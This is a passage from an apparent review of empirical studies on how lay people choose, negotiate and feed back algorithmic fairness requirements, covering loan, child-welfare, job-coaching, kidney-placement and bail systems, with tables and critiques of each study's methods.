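Ten people accepted some unfairness because they thought perfect fairness was impossible in practice. The amount of unfairness they accepted therefore partly reflects a guess about what was technically possible. If the bank had told them it could reduce the gap to 2%, some might have asked for 2%.

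### How three teams agreed on a rule

The researchers then formed three teams of six, putting people with similar choices in different teams so that each team would have something to negotiate. One person did not attend, so the third team had five. Each team had to find a rule that every member accepted, without help from the researchers.

| Team | How it decided | Agreed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Majority votes, then discussion | Conditional statistical parity for subgroups, then counterfactual fairness |
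| 2 | Failed vote, then compromise | Conditional statistical parity for subgroups, then counterfactual fairness and consistency |
| 3 | Debate | Counterfactual fairness, then conditional statistical parity for subgroups |

Team 1 eliminated the less popular measures by vote until its members were split three to three. They then discussed their reasons and decided to apply conditional statistical parity first, and to reassess a case using counterfactual fairness if someone complained.

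In Team 2, each member presented and defended their top three measures, but nobody changed their mind. A vote also failed because the members would accept only a unanimous result, so the team broke the deadlock by combining measures. The researchers conclude that giving reasons had entrenched people's positions, though people whose views were already firm would also have kept them.

Team 3 chose its rule through debate, but two members led it and some of the others said much less, so the rule may reflect who argued best.

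Three teams with different methods reached similar rules, which is encouraging, but agreement was easier because 15 of the 18 participants already had conditional statistical parity in their top three. The teams also agreed largely by combining measures, so few people had to give anything up.

Discussion does seem to have moved participants from consistency towards counterfactual fairness. If their original first choices count for three points, second choices for two and third choices for one, consistency beats counterfactual fairness by 23 points to 21. Yet all three teams adopted counterfactual fairness, and only Team 2 also kept consistency. In Team 1, one member argued that consistency was too complicated because someone would have to explain which applicants count as similar. Another member, who had originally put consistency first, sided with counterfactual fairness. Negotiation may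 therefore favour measures that are easy to explain to other people, and these may not be the measures people care about most.

None of these rules is a complete fairness requirement, because the teams had to agree only on measures. The tolerances that Team 2's members had individually set for group gaps ranged from 0% to 30%, and their joint rule doesn't include one.

The order of the measures also matters. Suppose a bank does not use gender, but among people with steady jobs it approves 80% of men and 60% of women. Under Team 1's rule, the bank could lower the cutoff for women until the rates matched. But a man who narrowly missed the higher cutoff could correctly complain that he would have got the loan as a woman. Under Team 3's rule, the bank could not lower the cutoff for women.

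### What parents and social workers found missing

Cheng and colleagues interviewed eight social work students, five of whom had experience as social workers, and four parents. The students stood in for users of the software and the parents for decision subjects. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not recruit parents who had dealt with the local child welfare system. The scenario came from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff have used a risk score since 2016 to help decide which reports of child abuse to investigate.

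In 90-minute video interviews, the researchers explained demographic parity with drawings of children sorted into a high-risk box and a low-risk box. In one drawing, the software labelled 75% of infants and 50% of adolescents high risk, which violates demographic parity. In another, it labelled 50% of each group high risk. The drawings for equalized odds also coloured the children who were truly at high risk, so participants could see whom the software had missed or wrongly flagged.

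The researchers then asked participants whether fair software should satisfy each of three rules for five attributes: the child's age and gender, the family's race and use of public assistance, and the alleged abuser's gender. Participants gave 60 answers per rule, supporting equalized odds in 67%, demographic parity in 43% and fairness through unawareness in 42%.

Support for the last two rules depended on the attribute. Seven of the 12 participants wanted demographic parity across the child's gender, but only three wanted it across age. Several pointed out that younger children are at greater risk, so equal rates would ignore a real difference in need. One participant suggested that the share of each group labelled high risk should follow the data on who is abused. This accounts for base rates, but the labels will reflect any past discrimination in the records.

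Participants liked equalized odds because they wanted the software to be equally accurate for everyone, but they also wanted it to be as accurate as possible, which the rule does not require. If the software identifies 90% of infants at risk and 70% of adolescents at risk, an engineer can close the gap by making it miss more infants. Most participants objected to this. One rejected equalized odds because of it, while another shared the objection but still endorsed the rule. An engineer who saw only their yes-or-no answers would think they disagreed.

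Other participants wanted the software to be more accurate for some groups than for others. One said that if accuracy had to differ, it should be higher for larger groups and those at greatest risk, so that the software would help as many children as possible. Another wanted higher accuracy for children of colour because they were more at risk. A measure of equality cannot express either preference. Explanation helped these participants say what was wrong with the listed options rather than leading them to choose one, as would be expected if the list is incomplete.

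The answers were also fairly consistent across attributes. For each rule, people gave the same answer for an average of 4.4 of the five attributes, whereas someone tossing a coin would average 3.4. This consistency may be partly because they answered the same yes-or-no question five times. When Luo and colleagues offered eight measures, most participants used different measures for different features.

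Individual participants were consistent, but they disagreed with one another. Eight wanted equalized odds for all five attributes, and the other four did not want it for any. They were unanimous about only one of the 14 prepared pairs of children. Confusion is unlikely to explain all of this disagreement, since participants gave relevant reasons for their answers, but a sample of 12 is too small to show how common each position is.

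### Asking about benefit and deservingness first

In an experiment with a comparison group at the University of Zurich, Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026, *Utility on the brain*) tested whether people choose different measures when they first have to consider who benefits from a decision and who deserves to. In March 2024, the researchers recruited 109 STEM students, who judged the system as outsiders.

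The students read about an agency that predicts which unemployed people would find a job after coaching, and coaches only those people. In the scenario, nobody finds work without coaching. All the students saw how often the predictions were right and wrong for Black and white job seekers. The 54 students whom the researchers had randomly assigned to the comparison group then chose directly between four criteria for comparing the groups:

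- the share of people about whom the prediction is correct (equal accuracy)
- the share who get coaching (demographic parity)
- the share who get coaching among those who would find a job (equal opportunity)
- the share who get coaching and find a job, out of everyone in the group

The other 55 reached a criterion by answering questions. They first decided who benefits from the agency's decisions: everyone who gets coaching, only those who get coaching and find a job, or everyone whose prediction is correct. They then decided whether a fair comparison should include all job seekers or only those who would find a job. The argument for the second option was that coaching anyone else wastes money.

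Their two answers determined the criterion. Suppose a group has 100 job seekers, of whom 50 would find a job with coaching. The agency coaches 60 people, and 45 of them find a job. If everyone who gets coaching benefits, the average benefit is 60 out of 100, which is the rate that demographic parity compares. If only those who find a job benefit, the average is 45 out of 100, which is the rate that the fourth criterion compares. But if the comparison includes only people who would find a job with coaching, every definition of benefit gives 45 out of 50, which is the rate that equal opportunity compares. Half of the six combinations of answers therefore lead to equal opportunity.

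The paper's counts imply the following choices.

| Criterion | Chose directly (54 people) | Answered questions (55 people) | Expected from 55 people answering at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | 19 | 6 | 9 |
| Demographic parity | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| Equal opportunity | 17 | 31 | 28 |
| Coached and found a job | 4 | 10 | 9 |

Students who chose a fairness criterion directly most often picked equal accuracy, while those who answered questions most often ended up with equal opportunity. But the second group's answers are close to what random answers would produce. Kandul and colleagues acknowledge this and note that strong but evenly divided preferences would produce the same pattern. The experiment therefore shows that a series of questions can change which criterion people end up with, but not that thinking about benefit and deservingness changed their values.

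The researchers put most weight on the rise in the fourth criterion, from four people to ten, because that criterion compares the groups' average benefit most directly. They report a z-score of 3.28, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. A standard test on the counts in the table gives about 1.7, below the usual cutoff of 1.96, so this result is uncertain.

The questions made no detectable difference to how fair the students thought the agency's decisions were, but the size of the gap they saw did seem to matter. After choosing a criterion, each student calculated it for both groups. Accuracy was 77% for white job seekers and 72% for Black ones, a gap of five points. On the fourth criterion, the figures were 69% and 46%, a gap of 23 points. Everyone was judging the same decisions, yet students who had chosen accuracy then rated them 4.2 out of 7 for fairness on average, compared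 with 2.5 for those who had chosen the fourth criterion. More lenient students may have preferred accuracy to begin with, but the result suggests that a company could make a system look fairer by choosing which measure to display.

Kandul and colleagues conclude that people's preferences are malleable and warn that others could use guidance to manipulate them. This supports the view that people construct their preferences while answering, at least when those people are students with nothing at stake.

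### When people learn that groups differ

An explanation can also give people new facts about the groups a system judges. For example, a system can apply the same standard to everyone and still be more accurate for one group. This is an example of infra-marginality, the problem that measures of fairness can differ between groups because the groups themselves differ, even without discrimination.

Suppose a lender knows every applicant's exact chance of repaying and approves anyone whose chance is at least 50%.

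| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 applicants with strong records | 90% chance of repaying | 60% chance of repaying |
| 50 applicants with weak records | 40% chance of repaying | 40% chance of repaying |
| Approved applicants who repay | 45 | 30 |
| Refused applicants who would not have repaid | 30 | 30 |
| Correct decisions | 75% | 60% |

The lender applies the same cutoff to both groups and predicts as well as it can from the information it has. Its decisions are less accurate for group B because more of that group's applicants are close to the cutoff, where mistakes are most common. To make accuracy equal, the lender would have to find better information about group B or deliberately make more mistakes about group A.

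In the cancer-detection study by Tong and colleagues, participants favoured equal accuracy until they learned that separate models for the two races performed differently. The questions also varied in how much training data each race had. The same people answered all 28 questions, so differences in the answers cannot come from sampling different groups of participants.

When the separate models differed by ten points, participants clearly preferred a combined system that kept the difference over one that set both races at the average. There is weaker evidence that they also preferred it over one that raised both races to the higher level.

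That last preference would be odd if taken literally, since raising the worse-served race to the higher level would help its patients and harm nobody. Participants may have doubted that such a system was possible. Tong and colleagues suggest another explanation, that participants treated the first figures they saw as the natural starting point. If so, participants changed their answers because they anchored on the figures, not because they learned anything about the cause of the gap.

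However, the results for training data suggest that causes mattered too. When the race with better results also had three or 20 times as much data, participants showed no reliable preference between the three systems. When that race had less data, they more clearly favoured keeping the difference. The paper's abstract says the opposite, that people accepted differences more when the imbalance in data could explain them. The detailed results make more sense, because a group that gets worse results despite having more data is probably harder to predict, whereas developers could collect more data on a group that has less.

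A fairness requirement may depend on facts that the user has not been given. A loan applicant might demand equal accuracy across groups, drop the demand when she learns that outcomes for one group are harder to predict, and renew it when she learns that the bank has few records of that group. Her values need not have changed. If the researcher stopped asking after her first answer, the bank would build a system that she might reject once she knew what the bank knew.

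One solution is a conditional requirement, such as "Accuracy must be equal for both groups unless the gap remains when the bank trains the model on equally large samples from each." An engineer could test this, and the applicant would not need to know the cause of the gap in advance. But she would need to know that the cause might matter, and few people would think of that without being told.

Of the 380 people who began the survey, only 85 finished it and passed the checks for careful answers. Of those 85, 52 rated their knowledge of machine learning above the middle of the scale, so the group was not typical of end-users. People who know less about machine learning might not draw the same conclusions from the amount of data.

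### Whether people agree more, or only feel that they have learned

Pierson (2017), in *Demographics and discussion influence views on algorithmic fairness*, surveyed 87 students in two computer science classes before and after an hour-long lecture with discussion. This older study is the only one here that recorded people's views at both points. The students had already read ProPublica's article about COMPAS, and much of the lecture explained that the program was fair by some definitions and unfair by others. They answered each question on a scale from 1 to 7.

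The question closest to a fairness requirement was whether software that predicts reoffending should remove racial disparities even if that makes its predictions less accurate. The men's average stayed at 4.4, and the women's fell from 5.3 to 5.0. Students also became only slightly less convinced that COMPAS was unfair, and that change could be due to chance. By contrast, support for using software instead of human judges rose by about a point. Pierson suggests it may be easier to change people's minds about facts, such as whether software predicts better than judges, than about which definition of fairness is best.

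The discussion did not consistently bring students' views closer together. Their answers became slightly more spread out on COMPAS and on whether software that recommends courses should use gender. This would be expected if people learn that a question is harder than they thought.

After the class, 92% of students nevertheless said that at least one of their views had shifted, though 74% said only slightly. Some may have changed their minds about COMPAS in opposite directions, which the averages would hide. There was no comparison group, and students may have given answers they thought the lecturer wanted. But they also became more willing to let course software use gender, which surprised the lecturer, so they were not simply trying to please.

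These results suggest that understanding the measures is not enough to make people agree on a requirement. The teams in *EARN Fairness* reached agreement, but they had been instructed to do so. In the Zurich experiment, about 65% of the students who chose directly expected their own criterion to be the most popular, although no criterion won more than 35% of the vote. People may therefore start out thinking that others share their idea of fairness, and discussion may reveal existing disagreement.

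There is better evidence on whether explanation changes the content of people's answers, but it comes from experiments in which researchers changed the facts or the questions. The researchers did not give one group a good explanation of the measures and another group a poor one, then ask both for a requirement. They also did not ask participants how sure they were of their requirement before and after an explanation, so they cannot tell whether it made people more confident without improving their answers.

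An explanation could also be useful without changing anyone's requirement. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) describes a study in which lay people in the United States made parole decisions with the help of AI. The researchers explained one kind of unfairness to them, discrimination in denying parole, and report that such explanations made decisions fairer. They leave to future work how explanations based on other fairness measures would affect people's behaviour.

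## Whose answers should set the requirement, and what happens when they are built into a model

Explanation and discussion do not reliably make people agree, so a bank that consults its applicants will collect conflicting answers. Some applicants will disagree with each other, and some will contradict themselves. For example, an applicant may say that nationality should make no difference to a loan, and then judge foreign applicants more harshly. The bank can build only one system, so it has to decide whose answers to use, and whether to follow the principles people state or the judgments they make about particular applicants.

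### Arguments for following statements, choices or both

The main advantage of a stated rule is that other people can inspect it. If an applicant says that the bank should accept lower scores from women, she can later withdraw the rule, a lawyer can check it, and another applicant can dispute it. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) asked people about software that favours historically marginalised groups over similarly qualified candidates, and noted that it would probably be illegal in the United States, while EU law might allow it. Nobody could judge the legality of 50 pairwise choices in this way without first working out what rule they imply.

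An applicant needs no technical vocabulary, such as the term "equal opportunity", to see that a bank has refused a good borrower. When she chooses between cases, she can also consider circumstances that a written rule leaves out, such as an income that fell during parental leave. But once software has turned her choices into weights, it uses those weights to decide new cases. If she never judged a similar case, the decision depends on the form of the model as much as on her opinion.

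Choices can also reflect prejudice or error. If a bank followed the choices of the applicant who judged foreigners harshly, it would build her prejudice into the system, perhaps as extra weight on a feature that correlates with nationality, where a reviewer might miss it. Following her stated rule would avoid this. But she may be mistaken in stating a different rule, such as equal approval rates, if she doesn't realise that some of the extra loans would go to people who cannot repay. Her choices may avoid those loans. Neither kind of answer should be followed in every case, and it is more useful to know which one she would keep after seeing where they conflict.

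This is the argument for showing people the consequences of both and letting them decide. Participants in the food-donation project were divided over which of their two models to keep, so a designer who imposed one kind of answer on everyone would have overruled some of them. But this approach takes time and establishes only what one person wants, and that person may fully understand a prejudiced rule and still keep it.

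Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, list the main objections to giving end-users any authority over fairness: end-users lack technical knowledge, their biases could end up in the system, and fairness may be a right that should apply in the same way to everyone. They reply that specialists currently make these decisions while the people affected have no control, and that end-users should contribute to the decisions but not make them alone. They let people change a model to see what such contributions do.

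### Changing the weights in a loan model

The researchers trained a model on 700 past loan applications from a financial company and used it to decide 300 others. They measured its fairness by disparate impact, which is the disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by the other group's. The ratio for foreigners compared with citizens was 0.718, below the four-fifths rule's minimum of 0.8.

The study analysed data from 388 people recruited online, who stood in for decision subjects. More than half had some programming experience or some familiarity with AI or statistics. Participants had 20 minutes to explore the 300 decisions, mark them as fair or unfair, and suggest new feature weights by dragging bars. They did not see what their changes did to the model.

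Overall, the 230 people who suggested new weights raised the disparate impact ratio from 0.718 to 0.814, just past the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. But when the researchers built a separate model from each person's average weights, 115 people had raised the ratio, to 0.91 on average, and 115 had lowered it, to 0.63 on average. We would expect an even split if people's changes had nothing to do with nationality. The two groups did not differ detectably in the weight they gave to nationality, and differed most clearly on credit risk and the type of loan.

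The researchers also averaged the suggested weights and recalculated the decision separately for each application, so the pooled result does not describe one improved model. Applications that nobody had edited kept their old weights. Two identical applicants could therefore get different decisions because participants had edited only one of their applications, an inconsistency that many people call unfair.

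People's marks give some evidence that they noticed the problem with nationality. They judged a larger share of foreigners' applications unfair (24%, compared with 16% for citizens), and most of their complaints about foreigners' applications concerned refusals. But the model refused foreigners more often, so there were more refusals to complain about. Most complaints overall (58%) concerned loans that the model had granted to citizens.

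Concern about affordability would explain many of those complaints. When asked how they had assessed fairness, 26% of participants mentioned whether applicants could afford the loan, 16% mentioned equality of opportunity, and 15% mentioned treating similar individuals alike. Someone who thinks it unfair to lend to people who cannot repay will object to risky approvals, and most of those approvals may have gone to citizens.

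The result also depended on who took part. Nakao and colleagues grouped people by their countries' published scores on six cultural dimensions, such as tolerance of uncertainty, and pooled each group's changes separately. Every group's changes raised the ratio, to between 0.79 and 0.89, but three of the 12 groups stayed below the 0.8 needed to pass the four-fifths test. A bank could therefore pass or fail depending on whom it consulted.

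### Marking decisions as unfair

*Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (Taka, Nakao and colleagues, 2023) reports two further studies on a larger, public set of loan records, using a more complex model and several fairness measures. When a participant marked a decision as unfair, the software added that application to the training data with the opposite outcome, so an approval became a refusal. This treats every complaint as a claim that the outcome was wrong, although the participant may have objected to the reason for it.

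The first study pooled the answers of 58 people, who did not see the effect of their feedback. The ratio of approval rates between the worst-treated and best-treated groups rose slightly for gender, marital status and age, and the gap in equal opportunity narrowed for all three. However, the ratio for age rose only from 0.46 to 0.47, still far below 0.8, and predictive parity got worse for gender and age.

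Of the 49 people who changed any weights, 39 changed the weight on owning a car, cutting it by 63% on average. They also cut the weight on gender, but raised the weights on income and owning property to about four times their original values. The 22 people who adjusted marital status more than doubled its weight on average, and the 23 who adjusted age raised its weight by 63%. A few extreme answers could have produced these averages. Still, many participants do not seem to have wanted a model that ignores every protected attribute.

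In the second study, 66 people worked with a model that retrained itself after each piece of feedback, and they could undo their last change. The screen showed the new accuracy and two fairness measures, the ratio of approval rates and the average odds difference, which combines the gaps in equal opportunity and predictive equality. On the second measure, 0 is perfectly fair.

Before starting, participants had chosen the statement closest to their own idea of fairness. The most popular, with 31 votes, was that people should be treated the same "whether they are protected by law or not". The researchers took this to mean counterfactual fairness, so they also calculated a counterfactual score, which participants never saw. A score of 1 means that changing the attribute never changes a decision. The table shows the results of later pooling everyone's feedback in one model.

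| | Original model | After unfair marks | After marks and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender: ratio of approval rates | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Gender: average odds difference | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Gender: counterfactual score | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Marital status: ratio of approval rates | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Marital status: average odds difference | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Marital status: counterfactual score | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
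| Age: ratio of approval rates | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Age: average odds difference | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Age: counterfactual score | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The unfair marks improved all three measures for marital status but worsened both group measures for gender and age. Adding the weights made the gender and age results worse still. Taka and colleagues describe the model as still fair on gender, but a ratio of 0.78 is below their limit of 0.8. Accuracy fell from 69.9% to 69.2% with the marks alone, and to 68.0% with the weights.

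Participants probably widened the gap between age groups unintentionally. As in the first study, many adjusted features related to affordability, such as income (39 people) and years in the current job (33). Those who changed the weight on property ownership more than doubled it on average. If older applicants are more likely to own property, a model that gives property more weight will approve them more often. A person could consider this weighting fair and still produce a worse score on both measures.

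Pooling the feedback also reversed its effect on the average odds difference for age, which improved by 5% to 7% on average in models trained on one person's feedback but worsened by 13% to 24% in the pooled models. Taka and colleagues point out that many participants gave feedback on the same applications, so the pooled training data contained duplicates, possibly with conflicting outcomes. The pooled models may therefore have satisfied fewer people than the individual models would have.

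Participants also had only 20 minutes, and 17 complained of too much information or too little time. Although the screen displayed fairness measures, 35 participants said they had assessed fairness by looking through applications and judging intuitively.

### Inferring one mix of measures from ratings

People can rate a model's fairness instead of changing the model, and software can work out which fairness measures would explain their ratings. Telukunta, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement*, did this with a program that predicts whether a donated kidney will be accepted for a particular patient. American transplant surgeons could use the program when deciding on kidney offers.

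The researchers analysed the answers of 75 members of the public. Each saw ten donated kidneys, with ten potential recipients for each kidney. The information on each recipient included age, race, gender, expected survival, predicted chance of acceptance and the surgeon's actual decision. Participants rated the program's fairness from 1 (completely unfair) to 7 (completely fair), first overall and then between older and younger patients, women and men, and Black patients and others.

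The method assumes that people notice the gap between groups on six measures and combine them:

combined gap = sum over measures of (weight × gap).

The weights add up to 1. Suppose someone puts half the weight on equal accuracy, where the gap is 0.10, and half on equal opportunity, where it is 0.50. The combined gap is 0.30. The method divides the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal bands and assigns a rating of 7 to the band with the smallest gaps. A gap of 0.30 falls in the third band, so this person should give a 5. To allow for uncertainty, the method predicts a probability for each rating rather than a single rating.

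The software starts with random weights, predicts the ratings, compares them with the real ones and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error. It repeats this for a fixed number of rounds. It fits one set of weights to the whole group, rather than a separate set for each person.

| Measure | Weight for age | Weight for gender | Weight for race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
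| Predictive equality | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Demographic parity | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Predictive parity | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Equal miss rates | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Telukunta and colleagues conclude that the public cares most about equal accuracy and predictive equality, and hardly at all about equal opportunity. However, the program did well on the first two measures and badly on equal opportunity, where the gap was about 0.5 for both age and gender. If people rate such a program as fair, the software can fit their ratings by giving equal opportunity almost no weight. People who trusted the program or did not notice the gap would have produced the same result. The program's performance cannot be the whole explanation, because its gap in predictive parity was also small, yet that measure got little weight.

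Another problem with the formula is that gaps favouring different groups cancel out. A program that favours men by 0.3 on one measure and women by 0.3 on another counts as perfectly fair for someone who cares equally about both. The gaps in equal opportunity and miss rates always cancel this way. A program that recognises 90% of a group's successful matches misses the other 10%, so the two gaps are the same size with opposite signs.

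Participants could not have seen some gaps. In the researchers' printed example, only one of the ten patients received the kidney, and she was a woman. Nobody could therefore tell how often the program recognises successful matches for men, so equal opportunity between men and women could not be calculated.

It is also unclear how well the method fits. In simulations with 25 to 100 artificial participants, the error fell and levelled off, and adding participants or kidneys made little difference. But when the software started with equal weights instead of random ones, it did not settle properly, which suggests that the answer may depend on the starting point. For the real ratings, the researchers report the weights but give no figure for how well those weights predict what people said. Even a good fit would not prove that the weights are right, since different sets of weights can predict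 the same rating.

### What an average hides

A single set of weights is a poor guide if people want different things, and the four-country survey of fairness measures suggests that they do. Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024) asked 1,000 people in each country to choose between demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and a simpler rule of selecting the same number of people from each group. Equalized odds was the most popular choice in China, equal numbers in France, and equal opportunity in Japan and the United States. Choices varied more by country than by gender or religion.

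A company that pooled all the votes would impose one country's favourite on the others. But the national differences may partly reflect how well people understood the question. The researchers analysed only those who answered at least four of eight comprehension questions correctly, which left 512 people in China, 496 in Japan, 284 in the United States and 241 in France. They suggest that the French answers could reflect support for affirmative action. They also suggest that people could have chosen equal numbers because it is the easiest rule to understand, or because it came first on the list, where people answering at random might pick it.

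The comprehension test removed more than 60% of the respondents, so it also affected whose answers counted. Excluding people who misread the rules makes the answers easier to interpret, but it probably also gives better-educated people more say, judging by Saha and colleagues' results.

Lima and colleagues found disagreement within one country. They ran two experiments with 1,193 Americans, one about software that recommends job candidates for interview and the other about software that recommends defendants for release on bail. Each person read about one version of the software. The "fair" version treated similar people alike regardless of group, the "affirmative" version favoured historically marginalised groups, and the "discriminatory" version favoured historically privileged ones. A comparison group wasn't told how the software treated different groups.

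People of all political views and races liked the fair version and disliked the discriminatory one, but they disagreed about the affirmative version. In hiring, liberals rated it about as highly as the fair version, and conservatives rated it about as low as the discriminatory one. In the bail experiment, opinions divided most clearly by race. Participants of colour rated it like the fair version, and white participants rated it like the discriminatory one.

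The average for bail suggests that Americans reject affirmative software as firmly as discriminatory software. This describes the white participants, who made up two thirds of the sample, but not the others. In other cases, an average describes nobody. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 6, 67 people rate a system 2 and 33 rate it 5. The average is

(67 × 2 + 33 × 5) / 100 = 2.99,

which looks like indifference, although nobody is indifferent. Reporting each group separately helps, but politics and race explained only about 2% to 3% of the variation in ratings, so people within each group also differed a great deal.

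The descriptions did not name the favoured groups, so people could support the same version while picturing different beneficiaries. When asked who was marginalised, about 82% named racial minorities, but only 23% mentioned women or men. Liberals named more groups than conservatives did. An engineer building the version people supported would therefore first have to ask them which groups to protect. Reading about past discrimination did not detectably change people's ratings.

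Voting avoids averaging people's answers but does not remove their disagreement. In *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input* (Simson, Draxler and colleagues, 2025), 517 visitors to a music research website made design decisions for a system that predicts whether people on low incomes have public health insurance. They split almost evenly between two kinds of fairness measure, one related to equal opportunity and the other to predictive parity. A majority vote would have left about half of them with the measure they had not chosen.

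When voters were asked whose data should train the system, about half chose every racial and ethnic group. The second most popular answer was white people only. Voters were also more likely to include a group if they belonged to it. A different electorate might have chosen a design that harmed people who had little part in the vote, so the law has to limit what a vote can decide.

### Whether a better score means a requirement was met

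A fairness score can improve in ways that users would reject, so a better score doesn't prove that a system now does what they asked. Suppose a bank approves 70% of citizens and 50% of foreigners, a disparate impact ratio of 0.71. If it refuses more citizens until it approves only 62%, the ratio rises to 0.81 and the bank passes the four-fifths test, although no additional foreigner gets a loan. This would disappoint someone who wanted foreigners to have better access to credit, but might please someone who thought the bank was making too many risky loans. Nakao and colleagues report the ratio after people's changes but not the two approval rates, so we can't tell whether the bank approved more foreigners or fewer citizens.

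A worse score is equally ambiguous. Nakao and colleagues, like Taka and colleagues, describe feedback that lowers fairness measures as bad or poor, and discuss ways to guard against it. Some of it may well be careless or malicious, but Taka and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as bad feedback depends on the measure. If a bank discards every answer that lowers demographic parity, it will keep only the answers that agree with a measure it had already chosen and could have imposed without asking anyone.

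The vote on the health insurance system shows that a model can score well without giving people what they want. Simson and colleagues built all 16,352 models that the options allowed. The most popular design was close to the best available trade-off between predictive performance and fairness, on both kinds of measure, so public input need not produce a bad model. But the design also used race and sex as inputs, which many people in surveys about hiring consider unfair, and its score did not depend on whether the voters wanted those results.

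To find out whether a model meets people's requirements, researchers have to ask them. They could show participants the old and new models' decisions side by side, without saying which is which, along with the approval and error rates for each group. Participants would then say which model they prefer, whether either is acceptable, and whether either meets the requirement they stated at the start. Participants in Taka and colleagues' second study could do a small part of this, because an undo button let them reject a change after seeing its effect. But nearly half of them had chosen a statement that the researchers matched to counterfactual fairness, and the screen did not show that measure.
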